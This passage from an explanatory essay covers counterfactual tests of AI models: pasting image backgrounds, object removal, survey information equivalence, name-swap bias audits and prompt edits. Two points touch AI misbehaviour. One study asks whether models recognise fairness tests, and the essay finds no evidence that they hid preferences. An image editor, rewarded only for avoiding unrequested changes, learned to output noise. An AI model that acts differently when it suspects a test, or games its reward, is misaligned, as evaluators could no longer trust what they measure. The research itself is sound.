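| Training pictures | Original pictures | Same-class background | Random-class background | Cost of pasting | Background gap |
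|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, all 1,000 categories | 96.2% | 82.3% | 76.3% | 13.9 | 6.0 |
| The nine classes, large set | 96.3% | 89.9% | 75.6% | 6.4 | 14.3 |
| The nine classes, small set | 86.0% | 73.8% | 53.6% | 12.2 | 20.2 |
| Small set, random-class composites | 73.2% | 71.3% | 71.5% | 1.9 | −0.2 |

Without the same-class composites, the networks in the first two rows would seem to rely on backgrounds equally, because both lose about 20 points between the original pictures and the random-class composites. But a same-class background still offers the usual clues, so most of the loss on same-class composites must come from cutting and pasting. The loss on same-class composites makes up 70% of the total loss for the network trained on all of ImageNet and 31% for the network trained on the nine classes.

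These networks date from 2020 or earlier, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest. Xiao and colleagues found that the gap tended to shrink as networks became more accurate on ImageNet. They could not explain why training on all of ImageNet gave such a small gap, since training with finer categories reduced the gap only slightly and adding more pictures of the same classes barely changed it.

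The last row shows that the drop in accuracy from pasting also depends on the network. A network trained on composites with random backgrounds loses almost no accuracy on composites, and it does equally well on both kinds of background. But it is less accurate on ordinary photographs, at 73.2% compared with 86.0% for a network trained on the same number of originals.

Two of the paper's most striking figures do not include the same-class correction. The first is that the network in the third row needs the background to classify about 35% of pictures correctly. Xiao and colleagues counted a picture if the network classified the original correctly but failed on the random-class composite, so the 35% includes any pictures on which pasting alone caused the failure. For this network, same-class composites already account for 12.2 of the 32.4 points lost, so 35% is probably much too high. The second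 is that 87.5% of the objects had at least one background that made a network predict the background's class. That is a worst case over many backgrounds, some of which may have worked because they clashed with the cutout's light or edges.

### What the comparison can't subtract

The subtraction works only if pasting costs the same in both sets. Let b be the loss caused by replacing a typical background with a random one, and let c(same) and c(random) be the costs of pasting. The measured gap is then

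b + c(random) − c(same).

Pasting is unlikely to disturb both images equally. A bird cut out of a sky background keeps a thin blue fringe, which disappears against the sky in another bird picture but stands out against the wall behind a guitar. People also tend to photograph birds outdoors, from a distance and from below, so two bird pictures will often match in light, scale and perspective, while a bird picture and a guitar picture usually won't. These extra mismatches widen the gap, although they have nothing to do with whether the network expects birds in the sky.

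Traces of the old background have the opposite effect and can make the gap too small. They favour the correct class in both sets, but they help most when the new background is misleading.

The filled hole is another possible clue, because its size depends on the size of the missing object. Xiao and colleagues tested this with a network trained only on objects against black backgrounds. On pictures with no object, it chose the right class about 23% of the time, while guessing would give 11%. A same-class background may therefore match the object partly because its filled hole is about the right size.

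Even a perfect estimate of b would not show which latent factor the network relies on. Backgrounds from the same class share places, weather, nearby objects and photographic habits, and the comparison replaces all of these at once.

### How far the background is from the object

Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, replaced the two kinds of background with a continuous scale. They removed objects from ImageNet photographs with inpainting software, which fills a hole with newly generated pixels, and a person checked every result. This gave them 1,137 empty backgrounds. They then pasted other objects onto 260 of these to make 953,862 composite pictures.

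The program placed each object at random and set its longer side to roughly half the corresponding side of the picture. It varied the brightness and colour slightly and sometimes tilted the object by up to ten degrees. None of these steps fits the object to the scene, so an animal casts no shadow and may float above the ground, even when the background comes from a picture of the same kind of animal.

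The scale comes from image classifiers. The last layer of a classifier has a list of weights for each of the 1,000 ImageNet categories, and similar categories tend to have similar weights. Bersch and colleagues defined the distance between categories i and j, with weights uᵢ and uⱼ, as

1 − (uᵢ · uⱼ) / (‖uᵢ‖ ‖uⱼ‖),

and averaged it over ten classifiers after putting their distances on a common scale. For each background, they ranked all categories by their distance from the object that had originally been there. For a background from a picture of a hen, other birds have low ranks. The scale thus compares two objects and never measures the place itself.

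All 35 models became less accurate as the distance grew. On average, accuracy was 14.5 points lower for the 25 most distant categories than for the 25 closest. The closest pairs serve as a baseline, like the same-class pictures in ImageNet-9, and Bersch and colleagues warn against attributing the drop from original photographs to these pairs to distance.

They also checked much more thoroughly whether pasting itself did more harm in some composites than in others. Among 18 properties of the composites, such as the object's size, position and outline, none had a correlation with distance above 0.027 in absolute value. Some cutouts are harder to recognise than others, however. Adjusting for this, for differences between backgrounds, and for size and position reduced the average decline from 14.5 points to 9.9. In a separate sample of 30,000 composites, they measured the jumps in brightness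 and colour at the object's edge. Adjusting for these hardly changed the slope, which went from −0.585 to −0.583 points per 100 ranks.

This is good evidence that visible seams do not cause the decline. It doesn't rule out other visual mismatches between an object and a scene, which Bersch and colleagues say they can't fully separate from mismatches in meaning. A fish from a blue underwater photograph differs from a forest in both its light and its usual surroundings, and these differences extend beyond its edge.

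The word "semantic" in the paper's title also needs qualifying, because the result depends on how distance is measured. Accuracy declined steadily with distance when the measure came from any of several kinds of visual classifier, but measures based on text descriptions or on WordNet, a dictionary-like hierarchy of concepts, gave differently shaped curves. On a minority of backgrounds, mostly scenes with people or man-made surroundings, accuracy rose with distance. So the result applies to distance as classifiers represent it, averaged over many scenes, and does not establish that every conceptually odd background makes recognition harder.

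A further analysis examined the internal processing of a vision transformer, a network that divides a picture into patches and then combines information from them. In some failures, many patches supported the correct category but the final answer was wrong, so pasting can't have made the object unrecognisable. But most of the decline came from failures with little support from any patch, and the analysis doesn't establish whether the background itself or its clash with the cutout caused these.

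### Taking the object out of the scene

Removing an object from a photograph can also leave traces of the object. If an editor erases a cow and fills the hole with sand, the cow's shadow may remain next to the filled area.

Winter, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *ObjectDrop*, explain why programs that only fill in a masked area often fail at this task. Such a program samples the missing pixels Xₒ from the distribution

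P(Xₒ | Xₛ = xₛ),

where xₛ stands for the pixels outside the mask. If the mask fits tightly around the cow, xₛ includes the cow's shadow. A shadow is good evidence that something is casting it, so the most likely filling is another object of about the same shape. A wider mask hides the shadow but also hides much of the scene, which the program then has to invent. Xiao and colleagues avoided learned fillers for a similar reason: a program might fill a hole in a flower with an insect, because insects often sit on flowers.

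The program predicts what usually occurs next to such a shadow, which is a question about observation. The tester wants to know what the picture would have looked like without the cow, in which case there would have been no shadow either. Winter and colleagues write the photograph as X = G(O, S), where O is the object, S is the rest of the scene and G is the physical process that forms the image. Removing the object is a world intervention that sets O to "nothing" and leaves S and G as they were.

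Winter and colleagues had professional photographers put a camera on a tripod, photograph a scene, carry one object away, and take a second picture without changing the light, the camera or anything else. The photographers made 2,500 such pairs. Winter and colleagues used them to train an image generator that had already learned to fill masked areas, and later tested it on 100 new pairs.

Each scene had a real photograph without the object, so the researchers could measure how close each program came to it. The peak signal-to-noise ratio, the usual measure of pixel accuracy, rose from 21.2 decibels for the original filling program to 23.2 for the trained one, or roughly a third less squared error. A measure of similarity based on another network's internal responses rose from 0.876 to 0.948. The trained program also received the object's pixels instead of a blank area, so training on the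 pairs may not explain the whole improvement. But before training on the pairs, the starting program tended to replace the object with a similar one and leave the original object's shadow. The results began to look good with about 1,000 pairs.

Fifty people also compared the program's removals with those of two general-purpose editors. They preferred the program's removals to Emu Edit's in 64.1% of comparisons and to MGIE's in 86.5%. These preferences are weaker evidence for a tester, because people can judge whether a picture looks plausible but not whether it matches what the camera would have recorded without the object. The program's removals of buildings also look convincing, but they can't be checked because nobody can take the building away and photograph the scene without it.

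The pairs also define removal narrowly. When a photographer leads a cow off a beach between two pictures, its shadow disappears but its hoofprints stay. The beach would have no hoofprints if the cow had never come, but tripod pairs can't train a program to erase them.

Adding an object was harder than removing one. The 2,500 pairs alone were not enough for the program to learn to draw good shadows and reflections, so Winter and colleagues used their removal program to make more examples. They erased objects and their shadows from ordinary photographs, pasted the objects back without the shadows, and trained a second program to restore the original photographs. They trained it first on the 350,000 artificial examples that remained after filtering, then on the real pairs.

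The second program repairs only some of the leftovers in the cow table. It adds the missing shadow and reflection, but the cow keeps its afternoon light and old perspective. Winter and colleagues acknowledge that they model how the object affects the scene but not how the scene affects the object. They add that a realistic-looking shadow may point the wrong way, because the program lacks exact information about where the light comes from.

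### Rendering the scene again

In a computer-generated scene, an object and its surroundings can fully affect each other. *PhysInsert* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rendered complete three-dimensional scenes made for the graphics program Blender, each with and without one object, and kept the camera, the lights and everything else fixed. Blender recalculated the shadows, mirror images and reflections each time. Removing objects that a scene's designer had placed avoided the floating and overlap that random placement would produce. The result was 12,951 training pairs, along with 275,310 pictures of the objects from other angles and in other light.

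The rendered pairs are world interventions in a simulator. Gong and colleagues then trained an editor on these pairs. The editor takes a finished picture and generates another one, so its results are input edits that at best approximate a new rendering.

The editor reached a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 24.4 decibels on 400 test cases from scenes outside its training data, compared with 19.3 for the model it started from and 22.9 for Google's Nano Banana Pro. Two other editors trained on the same data reached 20.7 and 19.5, so the data alone do not explain the result. However, Nano Banana Pro was not trained on those data, and the test cases came from the same kind of rendered scene as the training pairs.

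Gong and colleagues also had a language model rate how physically plausible the pictures were. Their editor scored 3.52 and Nano Banana Pro 3.48, a difference well within the margin of error, although one editor came closer to the correct rendering. A tester who wants to know what a changed scene would have looked like needs the comparison with the rendering, because many shadows can look plausible but only one is right for a given scene.

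### Two standards for one shadow

Other developers train editors to change as little as possible. *Scalable Minimal-Change Learning for Controllable Image Editing* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an editor called ARRO. During training, a model that processes both images and text lists the requested changes missing from each edited picture and the unrequested changes in it. The editor gets a higher reward for fewer of each. The researchers needed both counts because, when they rewarded the editor only for avoiding unrequested changes, it learned to produce meaningless noise, for which the count of unrequested changes fell to zero.

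To measure success separately, Chen and colleagues marked the target object in 600 pictures and averaged the change in all the pixels outside it:

‖(1 − M) · (x_edit − x_source)‖₁ / ‖1 − M‖₁,

where M is 1 on the target object. ARRO reduced this figure by 8.4% compared with the editor it started from. That is a real improvement if the original editor was repainting people's hair or redrawing a street when asked to change the colour of a car.

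Suppose the instruction is "remove the cow", and the cow casts a shadow on the sand beside it. In a grey picture with a million pixels (all the numbers here are invented), the cow covers 100,000 pixels and the shadow another 45,000. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the sand is 0.3 in the shadow and 0.7 in the sun. One editor erases only the cow. Another also erases the shadow, so the result matches the photograph someone would have taken after leading the cow away.

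| Edited picture | Average change outside the cow | Average error outside the cow, compared with the real photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Cow gone, shadow still there | 0 | 0.02 |
| Cow and shadow gone | 0.02 | 0 |

Each editor gets a perfect score on one measure and the worse score on the other. Choosing the editor that changes the least outside the mask would mean choosing the one that removes the object but leaves its shadow.

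ARRO's training reward is less strict than this measure, because it exempts changes that the instruction "directly" implies. Removing a shadow could count as such a change. But the published prompts contain no rule about shadows, so the result depends on the judging model and might vary from one picture to the next.

The conflict comes from two ideas of what an intervention leaves unchanged. Chen and colleagues take the principle of minimal change from causal inference and state it as the requirement that only the intended attributes of the output should change. In Pearl's definition, an intervention leaves the other equations unchanged, but the values they produce may change. Removing the cow from the scene therefore also removes its shadow, because the law by which a body blocks sunlight stays the same.

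Both pictures are useful for testing a classifier. If it outputs "cow" for the picture with only the shadow and "beach" for the picture with neither cow nor shadow, the shadow was enough to produce the "cow" label. Testers could never discover this with an editor that always removes shadows. The picture without the shadow is the appropriate one for estimating how often the classifier will report a cow on an empty beach.

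### Rendered scenes as a test

Bersch and colleagues mention one earlier dataset of synthetic scenes, *When Pigs Fly* (Bomatter and colleagues, 2021), which allows controlled violations of a scene's usual meaning or physics. Rendering also makes it possible to measure the damage done by pasting, for one model and one scene at a time:

1. Render a cow in a pasture.
2. Move the cow to a beach, with the beach's own light, and render it there.
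3. Render the beach without the cow, and paste in the cow's pixels from the pasture.
4. Run the model on the pictures from steps 2 and 3 and compare the outputs.

The composite and the full rendering show the same cow in the same pose on the same beach, so any difference between the outputs comes from details left over from the original photograph. The tester can correct these details one at a time, for example the shadow and then the light, and see which correction brings the output closer to that of the full rendering. If the corrections interact, their order will affect how much each one seems to matter.

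Rendering also has limits, partly because someone has to choose every parameter. Moving a cow from one Blender scene to another changes the light on it only because the designer gave the two scenes different lights. If all the beaches in a collection have a low evening sun, the results will describe evening beaches rather than beaches in general. The software can calculate how a given sun lights a given cow, but the designer needs photographs or weather records to find out what share of real beach pictures have hard light. The designer also decides which things affect each other, so a rendered cow leaves hoofprints only if someone has programmed them.

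The other limit is that renderings differ from photographs. Fur, skin and wet sand are hard to imitate, and real cameras add noise and blur that a designer may leave out. When a tester compares two renderings, any loss of accuracy that is the same in both cancels out, as it does in the same-class comparison, but the losses may differ. A network that can't recognise rendered fur may rely on the background more than it would with a photograph, in which case the test will exaggerate the background's importance.

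Testers can check for this by rebuilding a few real scenes in the renderer and making the same change in the real and rendered versions. For removals, pairs of photographs like those in ObjectDrop could serve as the real images. If removing a chair changes a classifier's output by about as much in the photographs as in the renderings, the renderer is probably good enough for testing that classifier on similar scenes.

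## Word swaps and what the reader infers from them

A cow cut out of a pasture photo and pasted into another scene keeps the pasture's lighting, so even a careful composite contains differences the tester did not want. In a text, a tester can replace one word without changing any other character. But readers use words as evidence about things the text doesn't mention, so a single new word can change what they believe about the rest of the situation. A text's implied context is what a reader, human or model, infers about the parts of the situation that the text leaves unstated.

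### Calling a country a democracy

Political scientists ran into this problem in survey experiments, where different people read different versions of a short scenario and answer the same questions. In 2013, Tomz and Weeks studied whether people are less willing to attack a democracy. Their respondents read about a country developing nuclear weapons, and some were told it was a democracy while others were told it was not. If the first group is less willing to attack, that may be because they object to attacking democracies, or because they read "democracy" and imagined a rich European ally.

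Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, define the condition that rules out the second explanation. Let Z be the version of the text (1 for "democracy", 0 for "not a democracy") and D a respondent's belief about whether the country is a democracy. B stands for the respondent's beliefs about the background, such as the country's continent, and Y for the answer. The researcher wants the effect of D on Y with B held fixed. The two versions are *information equivalent* if

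Bᵢ(Z = 1) = Bᵢ(Z = 0) for every respondent i,

which means that each respondent would believe the same things about the background whichever version they read. Assigning the versions at random does not guarantee this. It makes the two groups of people alike on average, but the word can still change what they believe about the continent.

Suppose 60% of respondents would support an attack on a country that is neither a democracy nor an ally (all numbers here are invented). Believing it is a democracy lowers support by 10 points, and believing it is an ally lowers it by another 20. If 40% of those who read "democracy" assume an alliance, but only 10% of the others do, support is 60 − 10 − 8 = 42% in the first group and 60 − 2 = 58% in the second. Of the 16-point difference, 6 points arise because more readers of "democracy" assume an alliance, which neither version mentions.

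Dafoe and colleagues predict which beliefs will change by assuming that respondents know roughly which attributes go together in the real world and update their beliefs by the laws of probability. Such a respondent moves from P(Europe) to P(Europe | democracy) after reading the word "democracy". The researcher set the word, but the respondent treats it as an observation and infers the country's other attributes from it. The experiment therefore reintroduces the confounding that makes democracies hard to study from historical data.

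In July 2015, Dafoe and colleagues gave versions of the scenario to 3,080 Americans and asked them about ten background characteristics of the country, including its region, wealth, religion, oil reserves and trade with the United States. The questions were about the country ten years earlier, so that the answers would not include possible consequences of democracy. In the basic version, the two groups' answers differed on all ten characteristics. People who read "democracy" were more likely to imagine a rich, mostly white and Christian country that was allied with the United States and had no large oil reserves.

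The researchers then tried three remedies. Telling respondents that the situation was general and not about a specific country made little difference. Stating the country's military strength, trade and alliances reduced the differences in beliefs about alliances and trade, and about the related matters of joint military exercises and investment. It almost never removed those differences completely, and large differences remained in beliefs about region, wealth, religion, race and oil.

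The third remedy, a natural experiment inside the story, worked best. All respondents read that the country had been a fragile democracy whose army would probably take over if its popular president died. An officer then shot him. In one version the bullet hit his head and the army set up a dictatorship, and in the other it hit his shoulder and democracy survived. Where the bullet hit is not evidence about the country's continent or religion, so readers had little reason to change their beliefs about either. Most of the differences in background beliefs shrank considerably, even for the alliances and trade that the second remedy had stated outright. The story still changed beliefs about democracy almost as strongly as the basic version did.

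In every version, respondents were less willing to attack the democracy, so the original conclusion held. The estimated effect was slightly larger with the assassination story. A failure of information equivalence therefore does not necessarily mean that a result is wrong, but the basic version alone could not have shown that this one was right.

Both of the better remedies have problems. Stating one background detail can make readers rely more on the swapped word to infer another. For example, if the scenario is set in the Middle East, "democracy" is stronger evidence about religion than it is for the world as a whole. Long lists of details also tend to describe countries that could not exist. A natural experiment can introduce something new, such as sympathy for a president who survives a shooting. Dafoe and colleagues checked this with a reversed story, in which the target was a dictator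 whose death led to democracy, and found a similar effect. But they could not think of a plausible accident that would account for the difference between a democracy like Belgium and a dictatorship like Egypt, so the result applies mainly to fragile democracies.

Readers may infer other differences even when they are told that a lottery decided the outcome. In another experiment, some respondents read that they had won a free childcare place at work in a random draw, and others read that they had lost. The two groups still imagined somewhat different companies. One possible reason is that the text didn't give the odds, so the losers could infer that the company offered only a few places, perhaps for publicity.

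### What a name can signal

Names raise the same problem, and researchers have used them for decades to test employers. In a well-known 2004 experiment, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers résumés with randomly assigned names. Résumés with white-sounding names got 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names, according to *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025).

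But readers can infer more than race from a name. Contexts' *Black Names Aren't That Simple* describes work by the sociologist Gaddis, who found that people are less likely to perceive a name as Black if highly educated Black parents tend to choose it. So a tester who picks the names that people most reliably recognise as Black will tend to pick names that also suggest less educated parents.

Dafoe and colleagues measured some of these inferences in a study of welfare applicants with names such as Emily and Latoya. When the text also rated the applicant as a worker, the names had less effect on what respondents assumed about work experience and criminal convictions, but they still affected whether respondents thought the applicant had grown up poor and would soon have another child. A natural experiment would not solve this problem, because it is hard to imagine a chance event that assigns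 someone a race without changing the rest of their background.

Several studies from 2026 examine how language models treat names. In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) tried to separate the effects of a name's sex, age, popularity and race. They gave small models 30 sentences with a gap, such as one about someone who had just turned 45, and asked which of two first names fitted better. All the names were among the 500 most popular for girls or boys in the 1980s or the 2010s. Half the pairs matched in sex but not decade, and the rest matched in decade but not sex. For race, they used existing data on how names are distributed and separated its effect statistically. They collected 300,000 answers.

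The table converts their estimates into odds ratios. A ratio above 1 means that a model tended to choose the name with that property.

| Property of the name | Lowest ratio among five models | Highest ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Listed first | 2.5 | 22.1 |
| Female | 1.28 | 2.20 |
| From the 1980s | 0.93 | 1.90 |
| More popular | 1.03 | 1.79 |
| More typically white | 0.94 | 1.21 |

The order of the two names mattered more than any of the four attributes. The effect of race was small, and it was slightly reversed in two of the five models. It might have been larger with other names, because lists of the most popular names probably leave out many distinctively Black ones. The details also need some caution because the paper refers to six models but lists five, and is inconsistent about the versions of two of them.

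Some of the preferences are sensible inferences. Someone who recently turned 45 is more likely to have a name from the 1980s than one from the 2010s, so it is reasonable for a model to choose the older name. But the models also chose female names more often than they did on average for the sentence about a fight with a spouse, which is not a sensible inference.

### Inferring something and using it

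A model may infer an attribute from a name without using it in a decision. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested this with Chilean surnames, some of which are strongly associated with the country's elite. Given only a person's surname, eight models divided 100 points among possible universities or schools for that person. They gave high-status outcomes 6 to 62 more points for elite surnames than for common ones, although the smallest difference could have been due to chance. They also gave these outcomes more points for elite surnames than for rare surnames with no elite association, so unfamiliarity does not explain the result.

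The same models then scored applications for jobs, university places, fellowships and legal aid that were identical except for the surname. For five models, the data ruled out any effect of an elite surname larger than a tenth of a standard deviation in either direction. The other three results were imprecise or borderline. Gemini 3.6 Flash made the strongest association, at 62 points, but the surname had almost no effect on its decisions. The applications came with explicit weights for each kind of evidence, which may have left little room for a surname to matter. Even so, Abdullah X shows that a tester can't assume a model acts on whatever it can infer.

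This fits Dafoe and colleagues' definition of information equivalence, which requires the versions to match only on background beliefs that may affect the answer. A surname that changes a model's prediction of someone's school, but not its decision, doesn't invalidate a test of the decision.

### When the test matters as much as the name

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, ran a larger test of five current models, with the main comparison fixed in advance. They used 12 invented applications each for hiring, lending and emergency triage, and paired every application with 40 names chosen to signal race and sex. The models rated single applications from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, and ranked groups of four. An earlier study of charitable aid had found that models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but ranked some of them lower when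 comparing them side by side.

The reversal did not appear. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In hiring, Black names got ratings 0.047 points higher than white names, a difference in the same direction as the earlier finding but about half the size. In the hiring rankings, Vohra and Ravikiran used extra data to rule out a penalty for Black names of more than about 0.05 places out of four. In the lending and triage rankings, they could not rule out penalties as large as the published one.

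The order of the applications had the largest effect. Being listed first raised an application's ranking by 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest difference between demographic groups was 0.049. The gap between these figures is uncertain, so it is safest to conclude that list position mattered about as much as the names.

A mistake in one of Vohra and Ravikiran's side tests shows how easily a name swap can become confounded. The schedule for this test happened to put Black names on weaker applications, which averaged 2.96 under the original instructions, compared with 3.39 for those with white names. As a result, Black names seemed to do much worse when the instructions were reworded. The difference almost disappeared when they compared names on the same applications.

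*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) compared two ways of indicating a patient's race and sex: stating them outright and giving only a name. In the larger study, which covered 17 models, none of the 1,386 comparisons between patients remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Responses differed far more between models than between patients. Depending on the model and its settings, the white male reference patient got the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses.

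Young and Matthews used at least two names per group, because with one name a tester can't tell a response to the group from a response to that particular name. They also measured how often a model changed its answer when the prompt stayed the same, because a name swap has to change answers more often than that before a tester can attribute the difference to the name. They cite research by Tonneau and colleagues in which different cues for the same group led to different, sometimes opposite, conclusions about bias. Writing "Black patient" and using a typically Black name are therefore separate edits with partly different effects.

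### Is inferred class part of race?

Suppose an employer calls back 30% of applicants named Emily and 20% of otherwise identical applicants named Latoya. A tester adds a sentence to every application saying that the applicant's parents were doctors, and the gap shrinks from 10 percentage points to 6. (These numbers are invented too.) Some scholars think the natural conclusion, that 6 points are the effect of race and the other 4 came from assumptions about class, rests on a misunderstanding of what race is.

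The case for holding a reader's beliefs about class fixed is that class and race are different things, so those beliefs confound a test of racial bias. There are rich Black families and poor white ones, and an employer who prefers applicants from rich families might treat both races alike if every application stated the parents' jobs. DeSante's welfare study with Emily and Latoya follows the same reasoning. DeSante stated how good a worker each applicant was, hoping to separate hostility towards Black applicants from beliefs about their work ethic.

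Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, object that perceiving someone's race is more than noticing a name or a skin colour. They imagine an anthropologist in a society that believes in witches, who shows people a woman waving a stick and moving her lips, with or without a pointed hat and warts. People who see the hat and warts see a witch casting a spell, while the others see a woman talking to herself. The hat and warts change how people interpret the whole scene, rather than adding one fact about the woman. If the anthropologist removed every belief about magic to isolate "the effect of perceiving a witch", that would also remove most of what people there mean by a witch.

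Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that race works in a similar way, because social inequalities and the meanings attached to them make a name or a skin colour count as racial. Studies have found that Black-sounding names prompt beliefs about class and criminal records. If such beliefs are part of perceiving race, holding them fixed removes part of the effect the researcher set out to measure. Statisticians call this a "bad control". Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's earlier *What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (2020) makes a related objection to causal diagrams of sex.

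They allow that a researcher may have a good reason to hold class fixed anyway, for example the view that employers do wrong only if they treat applicants of the same class differently. But this is a moral view about discrimination, so the researcher should state and defend it instead of presenting it as a technical step to remove confounders. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, goes further and denies that we can detect discrimination by measuring a "treatment effect of race". In her view, calling an act discrimination is already partly judging it, so we also need a theory of what is fair.

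Mossé and colleagues reply that causal models can accommodate all of this if they describe race at two levels. They use the example of a bird trained to peck at anything red. Changing an object from red to blue also changes its exact shade, say from crimson to cyan. We can still say that redness causes the pecking, because the bird responds to every shade of red in the same way. Race can likewise be a high-level description of many lower-level facts, such as ancestry, appearance, name, education and social position. Changing someone's race then means changing enough of these facts, which doesn't require separating race from all of them.

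The reply depends on causal consistency, which requires that different lower-level changes amounting to the same change of race have the same effect on the outcome, at least approximately. Total cholesterol fails this condition. A résumé test changes only the name and keeps the school and the jobs, and Mossé and colleagues acknowledge that this may not have the same effect as changing race in other ways. For example, "Howard University", a historically Black university, may suggest something different on Jamal's résumé than on Greg's.

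This last problem also affects the sentence about the parents. If an employer is surprised that Latoya's parents are doctors, the employer may give her credit for it that Emily doesn't get, or may doubt the claim. The employer's beliefs about the two applicants' class then still differ, even though both applications state the same fact.

The two sides partly agree. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann want researchers to state what they count as part of race, and Mossé and colleagues offer a notation for doing so. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann do not claim that tests of discrimination are impossible. Both sides accept the figures of 10 and 6, so no further experiment on the employer could settle whether the 4-point difference belongs to race. A tester can report both figures, say which facts each version stated, and let readers apply their own view of what race includes. If Latoya's application doesn't mention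 her parents, the relevant figure for her is 10.

### Renaming max and min

Researchers also swap words to explain why a language model gave a particular answer. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) automated this with a system called CHIVE. It runs a model on many real prompts, usually 30 times each, and a second model picks out unexpected behaviour. An automated investigator then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways, reruns the first model on each version, and counts how often the behaviour occurs. Another model then judges how well the results support the proposed explanation.

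In one case, a user had asked Google's Gemma-3-27B to explain an animation script. The script contained a function called randomNum, with two parameters named max and min, which returned

`Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min`.

With the values 10 and 2, this picks a random whole number from 0 to 9 and adds 2, so the result is between 2 and 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 answers. When the investigator renamed the parameters a and b, it made this error in only 1 of 30. The names upper and lower also caused the error, while multiplier and offset suppressed it. The investigator concluded that Gemma had relied too much on the names.

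The renaming did not change the program. A computer that runs the script gets the same numbers whatever the parameters are called, so the correct answer stayed the same. The edit changed some characters and, with them, what a reader would guess about the programmer's intention. Someone who calls two parameters max and min probably wants numbers between a minimum and a maximum, and the usual way to write such a function is

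`Math.floor(Math.random() * (max - min)) + min`.

With 10 and 2, that function returns numbers from 2 to 9, the same range Gemma gave. So Gemma may have described the function that programmers normally write under these names. This goes beyond what Karvonen and colleagues claim, but it explains why the wrong answer was so specific, and it fits the result for upper and lower.

Of the two pairs of names that don't mislead, only a and b are neutral. Multiplier and offset describe the calculation correctly and could help a reader who would otherwise make a mistake. The result for a and b is therefore better evidence that max and min caused the error. It also shows that Gemma could work out this range when the names did not interfere. The counts can't show whether Gemma skipped the arithmetic when the names were max and min, or did it and then gave the more familiar answer. A tester could learn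 more by keeping max and min and adding a comment that the second number is an offset. If the error disappeared, the guess about the programmer's intention would be a better explanation than the mere presence of the two words.

Karvonen and colleagues expect many such explanations to be partly wrong or to miss important causes, so they treat only the measured effects of the edits as facts. For their main evaluation, they used a language model to filter out edits that changed several things at once. It also filtered out behaviour that shifted for no apparent reason, as when small changes in phrasing gave a story's heroine a different name.

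In another of their cases, the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted" caused a model to turn a light comedy into a story of psychological decline. When the investigator changed the phrase to "I love being accepted", the story stayed a comedy. The edit removed the suggestion of addiction, which changed what the prompt implied about the character. That implication is the most likely reason for the darker story, so changing it isn't a flaw in the experiment.

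Predicting such effects without running the edits is hard. Karvonen and colleagues showed a strong model a conversation with another model and a proposed edit to that conversation, then asked whether the edit would change the other model's behaviour. Three tools for reading the other model's internal activity did not improve the predictions.

### When the model suspects a test

A model can infer from a prompt that somebody is testing it. Vohra and Ravikiran examined this with their groups of four applications. In some groups, the applications were identical except for the names, which signalled four different races. In others, the names signalled the same race and sex, and the applications differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. The remaining groups contained applications of different quality, with names signalling either four races or one.

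The researchers later showed each model its own request in a new session and asked what the request had been for. One version of the question was open-ended, and the other offered five purposes to choose from, including a test of fairness or bias.

| The four applications | Ranked as ties | "Fairness test", own words | "Fairness test", from a list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical, four races | 100% | 89% | 100% |
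| Identical except for a hobby or neighbourhood | 100% | 89% | 100% |
| Different quality, four races | 0% | 2% | 70% |
| Different quality, one race | 0% | 5% | 74% |

When the applications differed in quality, the share of models' answers that described a fairness test fell from 89% to 2%, although the names still signalled four races. Replacing the racial contrast with a difference in hobbies had no effect. So the models recognised the test from the repeated text, whichever detail varied. This is a problem for minimal edits, because the more closely two versions match, the more obviously they look like a test to a model that sees them side by side. When the models saw one application at a time, none of the answers they gave in their own words mentioned a fairness test.

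The results from the list are much less informative. Models chose "fairness test" for 74% of the groups in which all the names came from one race, even though these groups had no racial contrast to notice. Including that option on the list seems to have prompted models to choose it. Both questions also record only a model's answers about a request, which may differ from what influenced its original ranking.

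The ties also don't show that the models hid a preference because they suspected a test. The instructions allowed equal ranks, and a tie is the obvious answer for applications with the same qualifications. The experiment never separated identical text from a recognisable test, so both explanations predict ties.

### Which inferences belong in the result

Whether an inference spoils a test depends on what the tester wants to know.

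If a company uses a model to screen applications and wants to know what happens to people called Latoya, everything the model infers from the name belongs in the result, because the model will make the same inferences about real applicants with that name. The same is true of max and min when a programmer wants to know which names lead to wrong explanations of code. In such cases the goal is to measure the effect of the words themselves, so information equivalence is unnecessary.

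If the tester wants to measure the effect of one attribute with the others held fixed, such as age without class, then any other inference that affects the output confounds the test. The tester can state the other attributes, use several names with different associations, or tell a story in which chance decides the attribute.

A question about a change in the world usually calls for an interventional counterfactual. Suppose someone wants to know how opinion would change if a particular dictatorship became a democracy. If readers infer that the country trades more, that may be a real consequence, because democracy may lead to more trade over the years. But becoming a democracy can't change a country's location, so a reader who infers that it is in Europe has imagined a different country, and the tester should remove that part of the effect.

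A model's suspicion that it is being tested is a flaw in any study meant to predict how the model behaves in ordinary use, but it is what researchers are studying when they want to know which features of a prompt make a model describe the prompt as a test.

A tester can look for unwanted inferences by asking the model about the background, as Dafoe and colleagues asked their respondents about the country. This is best done in a separate session, with the model answering in its own words, because a list of answers can prompt the inference it is meant to measure. If the model does infer, say, a poor family from a name, the tester can then state the family's circumstances outright and vary them while keeping the name the same. If this changes the decision, the inference is a plausible explanation for the name's effect. If it doesn't, as the Chilean surnames suggest may often happen, the inference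 is probably harmless in that task.

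## Rewriting a text to change one attribute

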